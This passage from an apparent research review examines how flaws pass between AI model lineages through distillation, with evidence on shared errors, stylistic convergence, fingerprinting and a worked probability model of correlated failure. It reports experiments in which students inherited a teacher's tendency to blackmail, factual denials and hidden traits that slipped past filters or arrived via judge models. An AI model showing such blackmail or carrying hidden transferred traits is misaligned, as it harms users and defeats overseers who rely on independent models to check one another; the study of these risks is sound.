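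AI-generated text is far more common on newer pages. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. According to the Pew Research Center's methodology for the survey, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, so the figure may not hold for the whole web. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) found a similar share, 35%, for newly published websites by mid-2025.

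These figures don't measure the share of model-written text in training sets, because developers select and weight the pages they crawl. Model-written text is also less common on heavily linked sites. Visokay and colleagues found it on 11.6% of pages in the most central group of sites, which includes WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages in the least central group, which is mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites.

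The surveys also don't identify which model wrote a page, so they can't show how widely text from any one lineage has spread. If one developer's models had written a fifth of the model-written pages, their text would appear on about 5% of the web. In Google's fine-tuning experiments, a share that small would have passed on little of Gemini's doubt about the date, but perhaps a noticeable tendency to blackmail. It is not known whether pretraining on web pages works the same way.

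### Lineages that train on each other

Vo and colleagues point out that real models form networks, in which a model learns from many sources that have learned from others. No experiment has yet followed a particular flaw through a network where several lineages with different base models train on each other. Mixing might dilute the flaw until it disappears, or the flaw might return to a model through several others and grow stronger.

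Vu and colleagues have come closest to testing how flaws spread between different developers' models over many generations. They fine-tuned three copies of a small model, OPT-350m, on science questions, school mathematics and school science respectively. For 15 generations, each copy trained on text that all three had written, in some runs mixed with its original data. When half the data was new model-written text, useful knowledge spread between the copies, and they became about equally good at one another's tasks. But all three copies started from the same model, and the researchers measured general performance rather than any particular flaw.

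Theory about such networks has advanced faster than experiments. In *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) derive a limit on how different the models can remain and show that training on each other's output makes them more alike. They tested their results on artificial data and small images, not on language models. Wu and colleagues show that a model's collapse depends on whether its sources trace back, directly or through other models, to reliable data such as human text. A model that meets this condition could still inherit a flaw from one of its sources.

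A small version of the missing experiment would cost around $1,000. Researchers could plant a flaw in one of three models from different families, then have all three train on each other's answers for ten rounds. This would take 30 sets of answers and 30 training runs, and Conmy paid about $33 for one set and one run together.

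## Observations of released models: shared errors and similar answers

Developers have trained models on one another's text for years, so shared flaws may already show in the models they have released. Researchers have measured how often models from different developers make the same mistakes, give similar answers and claim the same maker. These studies lack a control group, because nobody has built a second set of commercial models without other models' text. Distillation is therefore only one possible cause of a similarity, and each cause should leave different signs:

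| Possible cause | Sign that would support it |
|---|---|
| Training on another model's text | A rare quirk appears in a developer's models only after the teacher's release |
| The same web text | The error or phrase also appears on pages older than both models |
| The same benchmarks | The similarity shrinks on newly written questions |
| Similar training methods | Models become more alike after fine-tuning, even without a common teacher |
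| Web pages that mention other models | A model uses another model's name but not its style or errors |

### Agreement beyond what accuracy predicts

Two good models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on an older measure, error consistency, which subtracts this expected agreement. Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly:

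| | Expected if errors are independent | Observed in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 86 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 6 |
| One right, one wrong | 18 | 8 |

The models are both right or both wrong on 92 questions, 10 more than the expected 82. The largest possible excess is 18, so error consistency is 10/18, or about 0.56. A score of 0 means the models agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same questions.

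Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. CAPA, the measure Goel and colleagues propose, counts only identical answers, and it can also use the probability each model gives to every option. With four options per question, two independent errors match a third of the time, so the expected agreement is 81.33%. If the models in the example picked the same wrong option on four of their six shared errors, they agree on 90 questions. CAPA is then (0.90 − 0.8133) / (1 − 0.8133), or about 0.46.

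Both formulas treat all questions as equally hard. Suppose instead that 80 questions are so easy that neither model misses any, and that each model misses half of the other 20 at random. Each still scores 90%, but they now miss about five of the same questions instead of one. Error consistency is 0.44, even though the models share no flaw.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that all 32 models disagreed with the human answer on 38, 8 and 4 items in three datasets. Independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. The paper notes that differences in difficulty between items could also produce this pattern.

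### Shared errors across developers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) avoided part of the problem by looking only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. It compared 71 models from Helm, a public leaderboard, on 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

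Even unrelated models will agree more often than random choice would produce, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If 70% of models that err pick the same tempting option and the rest split evenly between the other two wrong options, unrelated models will agree 0.7² + 2 × 0.15², or 53.5%, of the time, which is close to the Helm figure.

Kim and colleagues also estimated how much various features of a pair of models contributed to their agreement. A shared developer added about 7 percentage points on the second leaderboard and 2 on Helm. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where agreement rose by about 5 points for each standard deviation that either model's accuracy was above average. Most of the agreement therefore can't come from companies building models on their own earlier work.

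Goel and colleagues also found, among 130 models, that more accurate models make more similar errors. They compared each model only with models from other developers, to keep distillation from confounding the result. This doesn't rule out distillation between companies, which the published recipes show is common. The trend was stronger in models fine-tuned to follow instructions, which either shared teachers or similar training methods could explain. Errors were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend.

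Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of the errors that models share. If the key is wrong on three questions in 100, two models that know the right answers will give the same answers to all three and be marked wrong. Those three questions are a small share of the errors of a model that misses 40, but almost a third of the errors of a model that misses 10. But such mistakes mattered little in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which had small models estimate quantities and found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, but removing them barely changed the models' average errors.

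That study also found no clear difference between pairs of models from the same family and other pairs, which counts against lineage as the main cause. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, did find a difference. They trained simple classifiers to read from the activations of 15 open models whether each treated a claim as true. The errors correlated at 0.36 within families and 0.26 between families.

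Even so, choosing a checker from another family hardly reduced the number of false claims that both models accepted. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 4% of the time. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors raises this to 9.8%, and a correlation of 0.26 raises it to 8.2%. Gorbett and colleagues measured 9.8% for models from the same family and 8.9% for models from different families. With another kind of classifier the order was reversed, at 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them. A more accurate checker may therefore be a better choice than one from a different family.

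Some shared errors probably come from gaps in human writing. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) describes four models that all gave the same wrong answers to 172 of 3,000 questions about the world's writing systems. If there is little online about a minor script, separately trained models may all give answers that are true of better-known scripts instead. To test this, researchers could check whether the same mistakes appear on old web pages, or in base models that predate most model-written text.

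Forecasting questions help test whether leaked benchmark answers explain the similarity between models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, and 0.78 after the researchers removed questions whose outcomes might have been in the training data. The paper cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the human figures come from other research and because every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

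Two models in Kim and colleagues' data are too alike for any of these explanations. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, or roughly 3,100, and chose the same wrong option on all but about four of them (99.87% agreement). By comparison, two Llama models with a known common origin agreed on 97% of their shared errors. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between text-unicorn and Palmyra. Shared weights or a mix-up in the leaderboard's data seem more likely than distillation, because student models rarely copy their teachers that exactly.

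Whatever their cause, shared errors make it harder for one model to check another. Goel and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-72B to grade other models' answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of the answers from the small Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%. All nine models they tested as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy.

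### Similar answers to open-ended requests

Models also give similar answers to requests that have no wrong answer. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They converted the answers into vectors that represent meaning and measured the cosine similarity between them. The average similarity between different models was 0.71 to 0.82. It was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of phone cases.

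Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and contamination from synthetic text as possible causes, but don't choose between them. OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's commercial Qwen models were unusually similar to models outside their families. A model that many developers had used as a teacher would show this pattern, but so would any model that tends to give the most typical answer.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that the similarity scores overstate convergence. Answers to the same request share a subject and a format, so they look alike even when their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8, the original study's threshold for convergence. The original study's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains.

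Neither study compared models with people, but Kim and colleagues cite work by Wenger and Kenett that did. Wenger and Kenett found that models' creative answers were much more similar to each other than people's were.

The best-known example comes from asking models for a metaphor about time. In Schaeffer and colleagues' sample of 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river, as did 90.2% of the answers they got from Jiang's team. People made this comparison long before language models existed, so web text is enough to explain why every model can produce it. It's less clear why the models produce it so often. Fine-tuning that rewards safe, typical answers could create this tendency in each model separately, and so could imitation of a teacher model that already had it. To separate these causes, researchers would need to fine-tune copies of one base model by the same method,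 with and without a teacher's answers.

Similarity in meaning between two models' open-ended answers is also a poor predictor of shared errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models from 20 providers on the same kind of open-ended requests, then checked which pairs gave the same wrong answers on ten benchmarks. After they adjusted for accuracy, pairs whose open-ended answers differed more in meaning shared about as many errors as other pairs.

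A measure based on file compression did better. If two models build their answers in similar ways, a compression program can store the answers together in less space than it would otherwise need. Tieman and Markou removed the part of this effect that came only from answer length and the mix of characters. Pairs of models that were still far apart after this adjustment shared somewhat fewer errors on all ten benchmarks. The average correlation between distance and shared errors was −0.22 after Tieman and Markou also controlled for meaning. Groups of five models chosen for variety on this measure gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally accurate groups.

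Two models may choose the same wrong option simply because it is tempting, so Tieman and Markou used the other 36 models to estimate how often a pair's errors would match anyway. This correction also discounts wrong answers that nearly all the models favour, so the results show which pairs are unusually alike, not how alike all 38 models are. Tieman and Markou suspect that shared data, similar designs and possibly distillation have left little variety to exploit, but they didn't test these causes.

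### Models that name the wrong maker

Some models name the wrong company as their developer. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models did this, most often naming OpenAI. In *STEMMA* (2026), most false claims about a model's developer named companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Distillation can cause such a claim, as it did when Conmy's Qwen student called itself Gemma, but text from the web could too. Web pages mention the best-known companies most often, and many of those pages contain conversations in which a chatbot introduces itself. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) describes a related mistake, in which a model gives links or documentation for another company's service, and attributes it to training data that mention popular models and services. A model could learn from such pages alone to say that OpenAI made it, without learning anything else from OpenAI's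 models.

A service may also be running a different model from the one its customers think they are using. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot passed some customers' requests to Claude. If so, an answer to one of those requests that named Anthropic would have been correct. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a way to identify the model behind a service from its one-word answers. The method matched 92 services to the models they advertised and found four mismatches. One service advertised DeepSeek V4 Flash and named DeepSeek in its replies, but its one-word answers looked more like those of Qwen or Grok models. The test didn't establish which model the service was running.

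A model's correct answer about its maker doesn't prove that it is independent of other companies' models either. Developers can easily remove other companies' names from training data, and in Conmy's experiment doing so changed what the student called itself but not how much distress it expressed. Researchers would learn more by checking whether a model that names another company as its maker also shares the rare errors of that company's models.

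### Family trees built from outputs

Biologists infer how species are related from differences in their genes. *PhyloLM* (2024) applies this idea to language models by comparing how often they produce the same tokens. *LLM DNA* (2025) builds a family tree of models with neighbour joining, a standard method in biology that repeatedly connects the two branches that are closest relative to their distance from all the others. The tree generally matched the order in which models were released, such as Llama 2 before Llama 3, even though the method did not use release dates.

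Recovering known families is easier than detecting undisclosed teachers. Neighbour joining produces a tree from any set of distances, whether or not the models are related. Branches in such a tree can split but never merge, so it cannot show that a model such as Olmo 3 had teachers from several developers. Models from two developers who used the same web data and similar methods could also sit on neighbouring branches without any distillation.

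*TokenPrint* (2026) partly addresses this problem by calibrating similarity scores against relationships that developers have documented. It treats the results as hypotheses about lineage to be checked with more targeted tests.

One such test, in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), picked a student's correct teacher from ten candidates for all seven distilled models examined. But all seven had the same teacher, DeepSeek R1, whose reasoning is visible. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, accuracy fell to zero. The method may therefore fail in the disputed cases involving American models whose full reasoning is hidden.

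### Changes of style between releases

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, had 34 models from 11 developers each write roughly 75 texts, a mix of stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Other models then had to name the model that wrote each text, without a list of candidates. The best detector, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, named the right developer for 99.8% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. So even if models have grown more alike, they can still be told apart.

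Fable 5.2 also recognised several Chinese developers' earlier models, but not their newest ones:

| Author of the texts | Released in 2026 | Right developer named | Usual wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | January | 93% | |
| Kimi K2.6 | April | 77% | |
| Kimi K3 | July | 0% | Anthropic |
| Qwen3.6 27B | April | 89% | |
| Qwen3.8 27B | August | 1% | OpenAI |
| MiniMax M2.5 | February | 7% | Anthropic |
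| MiniMax M3 | June | 0% | OpenAI |

The change in Kimi fits Anthropic's account, which dates Moonshot's alleged campaign against Claude to May through July. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August, soon after its own alleged campaign, and Fable 5.2 attributed nearly all of that model's texts to Claude as well. But the detector had recognised few texts from earlier GLM models, so they don't provide a clear baseline.

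A model's newness can't by itself explain the errors, since Claude Opus 5.5 recognised nearly all texts from two OpenAI and Google models released after it, though a detector might simply guess a famous name when given text from an unfamiliar model. Desai and colleagues also measured style without a language model, by counting common words, punctuation and sentence features. By this measure, two random halves of one model's texts were about 0.2 apart. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and most of the newest Qwen and MiniMax models were only 0.21 to 0.24 from their nearest Claude or GPT model, whereas the same developers' earlier releases were at least 0.27 away.

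Similar training methods might also have given many developers' models the same dense, economical style. To account for this, Desai and colleagues removed the part of each style feature that six measures of density could predict. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were still closest to a Claude model in all three kinds of text, and the newest Qwen and MiniMax models were still closest to a GPT model.

This is the best evidence of distillation drawn from released models' outputs alone, at least for Kimi K3. It doesn't show how Claude's style reached Moonshot, which could have bought transcripts or used public datasets instead of querying Claude.

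The evidence is weaker for Alibaba and MiniMax. The US agencies accuse both of distilling Claude as well as GPT-5, so a shift towards either model would have seemed to confirm the accusation. Anthropic says that Claude's reasoning helped train Qwen 3.6, but Fable 5.2 attributed most of Qwen 3.6's texts to Alibaba. Either the allegation is wrong or a student model can learn from Claude's reasoning without picking up its prose style. In the second case, looking for a familiar style could miss real distillation.

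Many developers might also want to imitate the same style, or might arrive at it separately. A rare, useless quirk would be stronger evidence that a student was trained on a particular teacher's answers, and the teacher's developer can plant one. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) tests a planted pattern that appears only in answers to certain questions, here school mathematics. After training on 1,000 of the teacher's answers, only 50 of them about mathematics, a student showed the pattern in 57 of 100 test answers. The pattern never appeared in a student trained without the mathematics answers, or in any student's answers to unrelated questions.

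*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) uses a stand-in for the student model to choose words that will leave a detectable mark in the student after training. The method works even when the student's design is unknown, and it lowers the quality of the teacher's answers only slightly.

Suppose a developer started marking its answers on a known date, and a competitor's models showed the mark only after that date. Shared web pages from earlier years and similar training methods would then be very unlikely to explain the mark, though it could still have arrived indirectly, through a public dataset or a third company's model. Researchers would still have to test separately for any particular flaw, because Conmy's experiments show that a student model can learn from a teacher's answers without acquiring all of the teacher's flaws.

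## Calculation: when one lineage's flaw becomes common to many

Nobody has yet traced a single flaw through most of the models on the market. A small probability model can still show how much a common teacher raises the chance that most models share a flaw. Its inputs were chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimated from data.

### Five lineages and one teacher

Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of producing a model with a particular flaw, such as adding the tax twice on certain invoices. If the five lineages are independent, the chance that all five models have the flaw is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

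Now suppose that developer A's model is the teacher of the other four, and that a flawed teacher passes the flaw to each student half the time. A student that escapes it still has its own 10% chance of developing the flaw. If A's model is flawed, each student is therefore flawed with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. The chance that all five are flawed is

0.1 × 0.55⁴ ≈ 0.009

This is about 900 times the figure for independent lineages. The expected number of flawed lineages rises far less, from 0.5 for independent lineages to 0.68. Each student is flawed with probability 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.145, so the expected number is 0.1 + 4 × 0.145 = 0.68.

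| Flawed lineages out of five (illustrative) | Independent | One common teacher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 59.0% |
| One | 32.8% | 26.7% |
| Two | 7.3% | 6.4% |
| Three | 0.81% | 4.0% |
| Four | 0.045% | 3.0% |
| Five | 0.001% | 0.92% |

The chance that no lineage is flawed is the same in both columns, because a flaw has to arise in one lineage before others can copy it. Once a flaw has arisen, a common teacher makes it more likely to appear in several lineages. The chance that at least three of the five models are flawed, enough to win a majority vote, rises about ninefold, from 0.86% to 7.9%. The average risk per model rises much less, from 10% to 13.6%, so tracking only the average would understate the increased risk of a flawed majority.

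Little of the 900-fold increase comes from the students' higher individual risk. If the risks were independent, at 10% for one lineage and 14.5% for each of the other four, the chance that all five were flawed would be about 0.000044, or four times the original figure. The remaining factor of about 200 comes from the lineages' tendency to be flawed together.

The calculation assumes that the flaw passes to each student independently, like four coin tosses. In practice, the four developers might download the same public dataset and apply similar filters. If the flaw passed either to all four students or to none, with a 50% chance of each, the expected number of flawed models would still be 0.68, but the chance that all five were flawed would be about 5%.

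Using two teachers reduces the danger. Suppose A teaches two of the students and B, which was developed independently of A, teaches the third. The chance that all five models are flawed is then 0.1² × 0.55³, or about 0.0017. That is less than a fifth of the chance with one teacher, but still about 170 times the chance if all five were independent.

### Why more lineages do not average the risk away

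A buyer might try to reduce the risk by using more models. Take n risks that each have variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of their sum consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first doesn't depend on n. If ρ is positive, adding lineages can't reduce the variance below ρσ², the correlation times the variance of a single lineage.

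If a flaw is present with probability 10%, its variance σ² is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The table shows how much of this variance remains in the average, using the correlation of 0.26 that Gorbett and colleagues measured between the errors of models from different families. They measured errors on individual claims, so applying their figure to a flaw in a whole lineage is only illustrative.

| Number of lineages | Variance left if ρ = 0 | Variance left if ρ = 0.26 |
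|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 41% |
| 20 | 5% | 30% |
| 100 | 1% | 27% |
| No limit | 0% | 26% |

At this correlation, a hundred lineages average out the risk slightly less well than four independent ones would.

The floor exists because adding students doesn't change whether their teacher was flawed. In the illustrative model, each student has a 55% chance of being flawed if the teacher is flawed and a 10% chance if it isn't. With thousands of students of a single teacher, the share of flawed ones will be very close to one of those two figures, and adding more students brings it closer.

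Majority votes among real models have a similar limit. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. They compared the gain from voting with the gain expected if the programs failed independently. Votes among three programs achieved 43% of the expected gain and votes among five achieved 44%, but only 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Mixing models therefore helped, but adding more programs made little difference. The most reliable pairing in the votes, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, scored 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 that GPT-OSS scored alone.

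Even unrelated programs tend to fail together on hard tests, which may explain part of the shortfall. Nogueira and colleagues analysed unusual inputs separately for this reason, but found that failures were correlated on ordinary inputs too.

### Failures that coincide without copying

Programmers can also make the same mistakes without seeing each other's work. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the idea behind N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and a vote among the versions decides the output. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for an anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They could use reference books but were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass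 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed at once. Based on the researchers' test statistic, this would have happened on about 126 tests if the programs had failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

About half of the 45 faults appeared in two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Others overlooked one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared at both universities, so being taught at the same university doesn't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts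 of a problem are harder and lead different people to make the same error.

Knight and Leveson warned that the result came from one small application and might not extend to others. They concluded that voting may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

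*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million further tests, when the expected number was 115. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Programs from different companies' agents often failed on exactly the same inputs.

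The agents may share training data or ancestors, which the researchers list among the possible confounders. The students of the 1980s had no such connection, but their failures still coincided. A correlation between released models therefore doesn't measure how much they have copied from each other.

Voting among three of the agents' programs cut the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131. More than half of the original average came from one program that failed 10,469 times, and two better programs could outvote it. The common mistake was harder to outvote, so voting barely changed the 95th percentile, which was 429 failures for a single program and 419 for a group of three.

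AI lineages could also acquire the same flaw because their developers use the same safety methods. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* examines layering several alignment techniques so that one can catch what another misses. The layers add protection only if they fail under different conditions. If two developers rely on techniques with the same weakness, their models may fail under the same conditions, even if neither model has trained on the other's text.

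### Conditions for a flaw to spread

For an idiosyncratic flaw to become systematic through training data, five conditions have to hold:

1. **Many developers use one teacher.** A Qwen or DeepSeek model helped train every student whose teachers the developers named in the recipes described earlier. A chain can have the same effect. If A teaches B, B teaches C and so on, the chance that all five are flawed is again 0.1 × 0.55⁴.
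2. **The carrier has a meaning that other base models share.** Ordinary answers passed traits between model families in Conmy's experiments, whereas Blank and colleagues found that number sequences passed no animal preference between OLMo and Qwen.
3. **The trait survives filtering.** In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, a Llama student still denied facts about China after a filter had removed every answer it flagged as sensitive.
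4. **The student is able to show the trait.** Gemma's answers made Nemotron blackmail more often, but had no such effect on Qwen's base model.
5. **Later training doesn't remove it.** Google DeepMind found that Gemini models with only SFT scored much like the released versions on safety tests, although fine-tuning did erase the "wait" habit from an Olmo 2 model.

The illustrative transmission rate of one half combines the last four conditions. If the carrier, the filter, the student and the later training each let the flaw through 84% of the time, independently of one another, the flaw passes with probability 0.84⁴, or about 0.5. If every developer used a filter that let the flaw through only 10% of the time, the transmission rate would fall to about 6%. The chance that all five lineages were flawed would fall from 0.009 to about 0.00006, which is less than six times the figure for independent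 lineages.

One good barrier would therefore be enough, but the filters in current experiments are much too weak. Replacing the teacher's answers has worked better than filtering them, and would also lower the transmission rate.

The calculation also treats a flaw as either present or absent, but student models often acquire only part of one, as Nemotron did with Gemma's tendency to blackmail. If five models each showed a flaw only sometimes, and at different times, a vote could still catch many of the failures. The tax error is more dangerous because the same invoice triggers it every time.

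### Lineages that share a base

Products built on one released model need a separate calculation, because they inherit its flaws along with its weights. Suppose five companies fine-tune the same base model, which has a 10% chance of having the flaw, and fine-tuning never removes it. These numbers are again illustrative.

The expected number of flawed products is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, the same as for five independent lineages. But either all the products are flawed or none is, so the chance that all five are flawed is 10%, which is 10,000 times the chance for independent lineages. If each company's fine-tuning independently removed the flaw half the time, the chance that all five products were still flawed would be 0.1 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.3%. Companies build on released weights on a large scale, though not all on the same base.

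Products that already share a base model can pick up further flaws from training data more easily than products that don't, because the data carrying a flaw doesn't need a meaning that other models share. In the number experiments by Feng and colleagues and Tang and colleagues, transfer was far stronger when the teacher and student started from the same model.

The amount of data can also be small. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's full probabilities, a few hundred different texts, each reused many times, produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 texts did. A company that distils a large model into a smaller one with the same starting weights could pass on a preference with very little data.

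Filtering is also less useful, because the data may contain nothing that a reader would recognise as the trait. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested methods that estimate how much each token influences the student. Most of them identified the most influential tokens. But students trained only on the lowest-scoring tokens sometimes acquired as much of the trait as students trained on a random selection. So a developer who deletes the highest-scoring tokens can't assume that the rest are safe.

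A shared teacher can pass on a trait without writing any training text. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) showed that a student can acquire a hidden trait from a judge model that only scores the student's own answers. If several developers fine-tune the same base model and use the same judge, the judge can take the place of developer A in the calculation, and a search through their training text would find nothing written by the judge.

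Choosing a teacher with a different base model from the student's avoids most of this hidden transfer, but it doesn't remove flaws that were already in the student's starting weights.

### How good traits and repairs spread

Training on another model's text can improve a model's safety as well as its ability. In Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a description of desirable traits and had it write answers that displayed them. They then trained Gemini 3 Flash on the answers without the description. Flash improved on all four safety tests, which were deliberately unlike the training data. In one, a model playing a therapist had to avoid confirming a client's delusions. Flash's general abilities stayed about the same.

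The teacher and student both came from Google, so the experiment doesn't show that good traits cross between developers. But the mechanism isn't limited to one company, and other developers could also train on a good teacher's answers if they were public.

Training examples that are each reasonable can also teach a model a bad habit. The researchers tried to teach an early version of Flash to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, but it began asking all the time, even in reply to "What is 1+1?". The team noticed the problem only when they looked at many of the examples together. They then built a tool that searches whole datasets for overused patterns. A developer that publishes well-meant training data without such a check could give the same habit to every model trained on it.

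A second teacher can also displace an existing flaw. Google DeepMind found this with Gemini's doubt about the date, and Conmy found it with the Llama student's denials about China.

The illustrative model left out this benefit because it assumed that a teacher without the flaw does not lower its students' risk. If such a teacher instead halves each student's own risk, from 10% to 5%, each student is flawed with probability 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.10. The expected number of flawed lineages is then 0.5, the same as if the lineages were independent, but the chance that all five are flawed is still 0.009.

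A common teacher can therefore leave the average risk unchanged while making it 900 times as likely that all five models will fail together. Someone who uses only one of the models is no worse off, but a bank that uses the other four to check it has lost most of its protection.

This gives developers a strong reason to test widely used teachers more carefully than other models. If testing cut the chance of a flawed teacher from 10% to 1%, the expected number of flawed lineages would fall to 0.23, less than half the figure for independent lineages. The chance that all five were flawed would fall to 0.0009. That is still about 90 times the figure for independent lineages, so even a well-tested teacher doesn't protect against all five being flawed as well as separate lineages do.

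### Which of these numbers researchers could measure

Researchers could replace most of the illustrative inputs with estimates:

| Input | Illustrative value | How to measure it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a flaw arises in a lineage | 10% | Test many lineages for a fixed list of flaws | Few lineages are free of other models' text |
| Number of students per teacher | 4 | Training records, or marks planted in a teacher's text | Many developers keep their recipes secret |
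| Chance that a student inherits the flaw | 50% | Train students from several families on flawed and sound teachers' answers | The rate depends on the flaw, the models and the training method |
| Chance that later training leaves it in place | 84% | Test models before and after each stage | Usually only the developer has the intermediate versions |
| Correlation between lineages | 0.26 | Count shared failures in released models | Copying is only one cause |

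The inheritance rate is the most useful number to estimate, and for small students it is cheap to study. At Conmy's cost of roughly $33 each, 100 combinations of flaw, teacher and student would cost about $3,300, not counting controls and grading. If the combinations were independent, researchers could estimate how often the flaw passed to the student, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. They would need to choose the combinations before seeing any results, because leaving out students that didn't inherit a flaw would inflate the rate.

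They would also need more than one test for each flaw. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal in replies to everyday questions. A rate measured from one model to another may also not hold when the teacher and student swap roles. Tang and colleagues sometimes got much stronger transfer in one direction than in the other.

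A developer could count its teacher model's students by adding a watermark to the teacher's answers, which is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. Vo and colleagues note that a student trained on watermarked text retains a trace of the pattern. The trace is too weak for standard detectors, but a test designed to find it can do so.

The chance that five independent lineages all fail is too small to measure directly. If it is 0.00001, researchers would need around 100,000 separate groups of five developers to observe such a failure even once. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* makes the same argument about life-critical software, where acceptable failure rates are so low that no experiment can establish that separately written versions fail independently.

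They can only calculate such a probability from its parts, and errors in the parts multiply. With an inheritance rate of 30% instead of 50%, the chance that all five lineages are flawed would be about 0.002. With a rate of 70%, it would be about 0.028, or 15 times as high.
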